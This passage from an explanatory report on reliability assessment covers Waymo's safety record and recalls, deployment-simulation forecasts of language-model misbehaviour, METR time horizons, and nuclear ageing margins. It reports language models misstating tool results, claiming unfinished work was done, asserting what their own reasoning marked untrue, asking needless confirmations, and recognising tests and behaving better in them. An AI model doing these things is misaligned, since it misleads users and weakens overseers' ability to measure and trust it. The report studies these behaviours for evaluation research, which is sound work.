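| 5,000 | 98% |
| 20,000 | 92% |
| 50,000 | 35% |

The early part of the clean run rules out the ordinary bad system. But even the good system has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 scenarios without a failure, while the system with clustered failures has a 99.9% chance. A clean record that long is therefore evidence for the clustered system over the good one the assessor favoured. A single isolated failure would rule out the clustered system and restore confidence. This fits another of Salako and Zhao's findings, that a clean record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures.

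If the assessor gave some probability to the system having no faults, the confidence would fall less, because a clean run of any length is also consistent with that. If the assessor gave this possibility 10 of the 80 points, the confidence would level off at about 91% instead of falling towards zero. Salako and Zhao also found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. They advise working out, before testing starts, how much prior confidence the assessor needs for a clean test to be useful.

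### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the longest operating records of any learned system that controls a vehicle. By its own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

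The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. An independent study gives some support. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, though they count a different kind of crash and run to a later date.

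Waymo discloses several limits of its record. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. None of the cities covered gets much snow. The total mileage is also too low to compare deaths separately, and the totals combine results from many versions of the software.

Waymo assesses each new software release with separate tests and a safety case, and uses the crash record to check that process rather than to show that the release is safe. In Waymo's view, a good record builds confidence that the same process will work in new areas. This resembles the argument from past projects that Littlewood and Strigini analysed. If the process has succeeded in five cities, and a sixth is like a random draw from the same pool, their formula gives a 6 in 7 (86%) chance of another success. Freeways are a different kind of road, so they may not belong to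 that pool.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Freeways have few collisions at intersections or crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, which in Waymo's data account for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. An assessor at the time could reasonably have argued that freeways were no worse than streets. But freeways also have lanes and ramps that close for construction while traffic continues at high speed nearby.

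In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving in the city. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove into lanes under construction in the Bay Area, as American Bazaar (2026) reports, and Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day. In June it recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

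These failures came in clusters. Every car in the fleet runs similar software, so if one car mishandles a road closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. A million miles driven by a fleet therefore include fewer independent tests of unusual roads than one would expect from the mileage.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, after software updates and other improvements. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred it from every freeway in the state. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared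 video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The overall crash record can't provide this evidence about specific conditions.

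Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, and said that its surface-street service, with more than half a million trips a week, remained safe. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists freeway service in only five of Waymo's 13 areas.

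Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other covers intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished its update for this problem on 6 November.

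Flooding had caused a similar problem earlier in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. A car can drive for a long time without encountering a flood, a closed lane or an officer directing traffic.

### School buses before and after a software fix

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), shows that a new version can be worse than the old one. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars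 predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it.

The fault came from the way the unchanged feature for priority vehicles used the output of a changed one. An assessor who checked only the priority-vehicle feature would have found nothing new, and a clean record with the earlier software could not rule out the fault.

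Waymo knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions linked to the fault that led its cars to pass school buses illegally. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November and believed they now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents there, including two from January 2026.

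On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether Waymo's update was an adequate fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update, but stresses that the query is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has had no citations related to school buses since March.

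Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, but the period since the fix is much longer. If there were 12 incidents in those two months and 18 in the next twelve, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 6 to 1.5. The share alone shows that the problem continued, but the update may still have reduced it. Waymo's evidence could make the fix look more effective than it was, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met before and after the update, and how many they passed.

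### How a good average can include a bad condition

Waymo's injury record and the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard can both be right. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, not freeways. The record also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives through a closed lane and comes close to workers without hitting anyone.

Even if the record did cover freeways, a rare condition would hardly affect the average. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 182 in 271.3 million miles. If 1 mile in 10,000 ran through a freeway construction zone, and the cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate on city streets, those 27,130 miles would add about 10 crashes. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. That change would be hard to notice in a yearly summary, even though those miles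 would be extremely dangerous for road workers.

The lack of injuries so far is weak evidence that entering the closures is safe. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame and nobody was hurt. Even if those were three independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury per entry would be 63%. Because the cars were in the same closure and ran the same software, their entries are probably closer to one test than to three.

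## Do tests before release predict how language models and agents behave in use?

A general-purpose language model has no fixed set of operating conditions from which to draw a fair sample of test cases. California could bar Waymo from freeways because a freeway is a condition that regulators can specify. The developer of a language model can also forbid some uses, but nobody can list all the conditions the model will be used in. People use the same model to check a lease, repair a payroll program or talk about a divorce.

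Releasing a model also changes the mix of cases it receives. A model better at programming attracts more programmers, who give it harder tasks. In the formula p = Σ q(c) · p(c), the new model changes the failure probabilities p(c), and its users change the shares q(c) in response.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts wrote for governments, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report calls this an evaluation gap.

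*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), gives three reasons why ordinary safety tests can fail to predict how models behave in use. The tests cover too few kinds of use, test writers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show how much a model's failure rate depends on the choice of prompts. One of the company's standard tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times the rate at which it produced harassment in ordinary use (0.063% of replies). For sexual content, the test rate was about 60 times the rate in use. For help with non-violent crimes, the failure rate was 0.0% in the test and 0.011% in use.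 Because the ratios vary this much, an assessor can't use a single correction to convert test results into rates of misbehaviour in use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tried a more direct method, which they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
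2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Unlike methods that estimate accuracy without labels, it used another AI model to label the new replies. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

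Whether a behaviour will become more or less common is the easiest thing to forecast. In 13 comparisons of the simulation with Challenging Prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

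Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
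| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marked as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. The study's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled and ended up 21 times as high as the forecast.

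Across three releases and all 20 behaviours, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure makes the forecasts look better than they are, because a misbehaviour that is common or rare in one model tends to remain so in the next. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts in the study's tables have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

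Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this kind of copying. It did for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. An assessor can't use that pattern to decide when to trust the simulation, because nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. The forecasts are an unreliable guide to this, since one wrongly predicted that the rate of untrue statements would halve.

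The study's team disclosed an error they found after seeing the results. They had transcribed one of the old rates as 74 instead of 268, which made the simulation look better and seem to beat copying on average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

### Was the test unrealistic, or did use change?

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real service or because users have started to write different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

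forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate).

The first ratio measures the effect of changed use, because the model and the replay software are the same in both halves. The second measures how unrealistic the replay is. If one is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the unrealistic replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay's software and the real service's, which they have since fixed.

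So changes in use hurt the forecasts less than one might fear, but the old conversations were at most 15 weeks older than the new ones. As a harder test, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations, and the forecasts correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Conversations that old are evidently still of some use for forecasting, even though a model's knowledge of the world can go badly out of date in the same period.

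Rates also varied while a single model was in service, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from that model to the next. A rate measured over one fortnight may therefore not hold for the rest of the year. Some of the variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions.

Replay is hardest for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in one task. Letting an unreleased model edit files or send requests on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then judged which runs were real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator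 lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, where guessing would give 50%. The runs came from OpenAI's own staff, so they are weak evidence about customers' agents.

### Rare failures and new abilities

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. If it doesn't appear, the zero-failure rule from the start of this report gives an upper bound of about 3 in a million on its rate. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a month would have about 3,000 failures a month.

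New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to predict, because someone has to notice them before anyone can count them. The team's check of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, and only if the automated search finds every kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is a single case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then.

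Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations, then correcting for the imbalance with the same reweighting that Bishop and Povyakalo's tests rely on. This method finds rare failures with fewer replays, but it can't help with requests that are missing from the old conversations.

Such requests are likely whenever a model gains an ability. If users know that the old model can't book flights, hardly any will ask it to, so a replay will contain almost no cases in which the new model books the wrong flight. These requests belong to the untested share e in the worst-case bound, and replaying more old conversations does not reduce e. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about a sudden jump in what models can do.

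### Models that recognise tests

A language model may respond differently in a test than in use, because it can detect signs of a test and adjust its output. A road-traffic detector, by contrast, gives the same answer to a picture whether it comes from a test or the road.

Williams and colleagues showed a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of traditional test, the copy labeled at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework. Most of the clues in the tests were crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py".

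A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. To check whether it does, the team searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

| Where the model was working | Reasoning says it is in a safety test | Reasoning about who is checking it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional safety tests | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, as was the share of records that the separate copy labeled as tests. Replay avoids most of the problem because the user's messages are real.

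If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate its misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it treated 96% of test cases as tests, the measured rate would be about 0.14%, or a seventh of the rate in use. A larger test would not correct this error. The example probably overstates the problem, since a model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as usual. But automated monitors judged that such thoughts had affected the model's behaviour more often in OpenAI's safety tests than in simulated deployments.

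### Time horizons

People give agents longer and longer tasks, which creates another extrapolation problem. A developer who has tested an agent on tasks of an hour or two may want to know how it would do on one that takes a day.

Littlewood and Strigini complained that software had no scale of stress like the load on a beam. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

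METR has each agent attempt every task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

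The curve is an average over tasks, and results on a particular task can be far from it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR says none takes more than 30 hours.

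Because there are so few long tasks, results on short ones can change the estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the changed results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

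The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3.

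METR has since extended the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that should take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks. One open-ended task asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite, but even with longer tasks, readers still have to extrapolate from tasks that a computer can score to work that needs judgement. METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole.

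Using the same method, METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research tasks. A horizon of several hours in programming therefore doesn't imply a similar horizon in other work.

### Two curves through the same points

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the agent must get all of them right, and it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

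P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h).

This is the constant failure rate that Littlewood and Strigini assumed for software, except that time is measured in the minutes a person would need for the task instead of hours of operation. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

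Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of tasks that take 3.1 hours. The constant-hazard curve 0.8ᵗ passes through both points, and so does the logistic curve with h = 3.1 and β = 1.22.

| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 64% |
| 3.1 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% | 17% |
| 24 hours | 7.6% | 0.5% |
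| 40 hours | 4.2% | 0.01% |

For 24-hour tasks, the predictions differ by a factor of 16. More testing on tasks of one to three hours would hardly help to choose between them. Distinguishing 63% from 64% would take nearly 20,000 two-hour tasks, by the earlier formula for alarms.

A few long tasks are more informative, but five are too few to distinguish the two curves reliably. If the agent tries five 24-hour tasks once each, it has a 67% chance of failing all of them under the logistic curve and a 98% chance under constant hazard. It would have to fail about 38 such tasks in a row before an assessor could reject the logistic curve with 95% confidence, but a single success would be strong evidence against constant hazard.

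The curves also disagree about very short tasks, which matter to anyone who needs high reliability. The agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of up to 4.4 minutes according to the logistic curve, but only up to 2.7 minutes according to the constant-hazard curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

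### Which curve fits better?

Ord found that both curves fitted METR's early data about equally well, and constant hazard needed one number per model instead of two. But constant hazard predicts that the 80% horizon should always be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found it 4 to 6 times shorter. Errors in the human completion times may explain part of the difference, because they tend to make 80% horizons look too short.

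In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new analysis that used the Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the failure rate changes with time:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k).

This is the constant-hazard curve if k is 1, but if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The analysis found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. With k at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, the predicted success rate at 24 hours is about 9%, close to the logistic figure. The predicted rate at one hour drops to 70%.

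METR tested several curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, with the Weibull curve close behind. But the two can differ greatly at extreme success rates. In Ord's example, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible but concedes that the data don't settle the question.

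Both curves assume that success depends smoothly on the logarithm of human time, and even that is doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the shape of the relation from data on 26 models. Tasks barely got harder for AI as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but they got harder beyond 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's more flexible curve also predicted held-out results better.

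Constant hazard fits better on tasks built from repeated steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recorded 10,664 runs and compared three curves for how success falls as tasks get longer. Geometric decay, which is constant hazard counted in steps, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly, which no smooth curve fitted to the shorter tasks would have predicted.

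### A falling average can hide constant rates

The two sets of results may be compatible. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The average success rate is 70% for one-hour tasks. Assuming a constant hazard, we would predict a success rate of 0.7²⁴, or 0.02%, for 24-hour tasks, but the average is 4%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks. The failure rate would therefore seem to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

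Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this is always possible when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for most models in METR's data. The same logistic curve could even come from tasks in which the failure rate rises. So METR's curve may be correct on average over many tasks and still mislead a user who wants to know whether an agent that has worked well for six hours is likely to finish the next six.

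Repeated attempts at the same task give more information, because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the original data, it seemed to rise. This conclusion depends on the further assumption that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested the assumption of constant hazard, meaning an equal chance of failure at each step, with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous answer and two numbers from lists in the prompt. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain. The language model Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of the longer chain. Under constant hazard, 76%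 of runs (0.87²) would get all 48 steps right, but only 72% got even the first half right.

The drop on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists in the prompt were the largest single cause of the drop for both models. The experiments covered only one kind of artificial task and two fairly small models. But real long tasks also tend to come with more files and longer instructions, so a one-hour test may overstate how well an agent handles the first hour of a day-long task.

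When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. An agent's success on a long task may therefore depend on whether someone can divide it. In real work, someone would have to check the result at the halfway point.

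## How are ageing systems justified past their design life, and do those methods suit learned models?

Engineers also rely on checks during service to keep nuclear power stations and weapons in use for longer than their designers planned. They can't run a reactor until it fails to find out how many years it has left, and the US stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. So they combine inspections, tests of parts and simulations, and repeat the assessment at intervals.

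### Past the design life

A component's design life is the period for which its designers expected it to meet its specification. A review of practice for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes the end of this period from two other dates. At the claimed end of life, the operator stops treating the component as fit for use in its safety case. At the actual end of life, the component fails beyond repair, and often nobody knows when that will be. Designers often set a limit because they can't predict how a material will behave beyond it, so a component that reaches the limit isn't necessarily about to fail.

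The operator does need a new argument, though. In its March 2026 guide for inspectors, *Ageing and degradation management*, the regulator ONR expects the operator to identify how each component ages, monitor it, make conservative assumptions and plan replacements where doubts remain. Operators also have to review the safety of the whole site, usually every ten years, even if nothing has changed or gone wrong. They examine how the plant performed over the past decade and have to justify running it for at least the next one.

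Some of the evidence comes from surveillance specimens, which are samples of the reactor vessel's steel. Operators place them inside the vessel, closer to the fuel than the wall is, so that they receive radiation faster. If a sample receives radiation three times as fast as the wall, breaking it after ten years shows roughly how brittle the wall will be after thirty.

Accelerated ageing uses heat to simulate long storage in less time. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with each 10 °C rise in temperature, so a year in an oven 40 °C hotter than normal storage can simulate about 16 years. The method fails if the heat sets off a reaction that would never occur in normal storage, or if the part wears out for some other reason.

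Some ageing escapes both methods. ONR asks operators to consider "unrevealed" mechanisms, whose effects appear only when someone cuts a part open or when an accident puts it under full load. The original tests may also measure the wrong things. *Extended Lifecycle System Engineering* (2016), from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, warns that the data used to qualify a system can become meaningless late in its life. For example, inspectors might see that a material has changed colour but be unable to tell whether the change affects anything.

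### Testing a weapon in pieces

Raboin's *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (2013), a guide for newcomers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains that even before underground testing stopped, the US had too few tests of the nuclear part of a warhead to measure its reliability with a stated confidence. For reporting purposes, the laboratories assert that this reliability is 1.0, and they separately assess how far the nuclear part is from failing.

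The other parts are easier to test. Sandia takes weapons from the stockpile and tests them in the laboratory and in flight. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) reports that these tests mainly find manufacturing defects during about the first ten years of a weapon's life, and that engineers then increasingly use them to look for gradual change.

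Sandia used to record most results as a pass or a fail, which discards a lot of information. If 20 switches all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is still 14%. But if engineers record how long each switch takes to close and find that older switches are closer to the limit, they may see the problem years before the first failure.

Some requirements are too strict to test on whole weapons. If burning fuel engulfs a warhead, the chance of a nuclear yield equal to four pounds of TNT or more must be no higher than one in a million. By the zero-failure rule, showing this directly would require burning about three million warheads without a single such yield. Designers instead include "weak links", parts that fail early and permanently in heat and disable the weapon before the heat can defeat its safety switches. Engineers test the parts separately, then simulate how heat spreads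 through the warhead and which part fails first. They vary the fire, the heat flow and the strength of the parts to estimate how often a safety switch would fail before the weak links disable the weapon.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories summarise such evidence using quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. The margin, M, is the distance between a part's expected performance and the threshold at which it fails, and U is the uncertainty in that distance. The laboratories want M/U to stay above 1.

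Suppose a part can carry a load of 130 units and has to carry 100, so M is 30. If U is 15, the ratio is 2. Now suppose the part loses 2 units of strength a year, and U grows by 1 a year because the last thorough inspection is further in the past. After t years,

M/U = (30 − 2t) / (15 + t).

| Years from now | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 26 | 17 | 1.53 |
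| 3 | 24 | 18 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 22 | 19 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

After five years the part is still expected to carry 20 units more than it needs to, but the engineers can no longer be sure it will carry enough. If U had stayed at 15, the ratio would have taken seven and a half years to reach 1, so the growing uncertainty shortens that time by a third.

An inspection can raise the ratio again by reducing U. If engineers study the part in year five and halve U from 20 to 10, the ratio returns to 2. It then falls to 1 again after only three years and four months, because the part has kept weakening. In this example, M reaches zero at year 15, and no amount of study helps after that.

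In practice, U has tended to shrink. Raboin reports that the ratios for older weapons improved mostly because engineers came to understand the uncertainties better. In refurbished weapons, the improvement came from deliberately larger margins.

Engineers calculate M/U for the worst conditions that the requirements allow, however rare. For weapons, these conditions are usually "old and cold". An average failure probability, by contrast, gives rare conditions very little weight.

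### How good is the estimate of U?

Raboin considers U harder to estimate than M and recommends erring on the high side. Engineers usually combine separate sources of uncertainty by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes that the sources are independent. In the example, uncertainties of 9 from the material and 12 from manufacturing give √(9² + 12²) = 15. If a single cause drives both, they add up to 21. That lowers today's ratio from 2 to 1.4, and the ratio reaches 1 in three years instead of five.

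The meaning of the ratio also depends on how U is defined. Diegert and colleagues compare two cases. If U is a firm bound on everything the engineers don't know, any ratio above 1 means that the part will essentially always work. If U is the standard deviation of normally distributed random differences between parts, a ratio of 1 means that only 84% of parts will work, and a ratio of 2 means that 97.7% will. Livermore conventionally sets U at one standard deviation, so Raboin associates high confidence with ratios above 3 and recommends closer study of anything below 2. Staying above 1 is therefore a weak requirement unless U is a generous bound.

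Engineers assume a normal distribution for convenience. Failures come from the far ends of the distribution, where there are rarely enough measurements to check its shape. Raboin thinks engineers can waste effort trying to predict those ends accurately, and prefers a large margin.

In Raboin's view, the most serious problem is a failure mode that nobody has recognised. Each ratio covers one failure mode. A warhead has about 100 detailed functional requirements, and more than 500 characteristics can affect them, so engineers calculate many ratios. But a failure mode missing from their list has no M or U, and making the other uncertainties larger doesn't compensate for the omission.

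Reliability reports to the US Department of Defense included statistical confidence levels until the mid-1960s. The laboratories dropped them because they reflected only sampling error, and readers might have thought they also covered errors of judgement. Diegert and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) and want it to inform decisions without settling them.

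### Simulators that fit the past

Where tests are impossible, engineers often estimate the margin (M) and uncertainty (U) using a simulator tuned to old measurements. A good fit to those measurements can give them false confidence.

Suppose engineers want to know how much strength a seal loses with age. Their simulator assumes a steady loss of θ · t after t years, but the actual loss speeds up slightly, following t + 0.02t². They measure the loss once a year for ten years, with a typical error of 1 unit, and choose the θ that best fits the data. With the best fit, θ = 1.16, the simulator stays within about 0.4 units of the actual loss over those ten years, so its error is hard to distinguish from measurement noise.

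For year 30, the simulator predicts a loss of 34.7 units, with a 95% interval of 31.7 to 37.7. The true loss is 48. Taking four times as many measurements in the same ten years would have halved the width of the interval but left it centred on the same wrong value.

The gap between reality and the best-tuned version of a simulator is called model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that statisticians should include it explicitly. In simplified form,

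measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error,

where x stands for the conditions and δ(x) is the discrepancy under those conditions.

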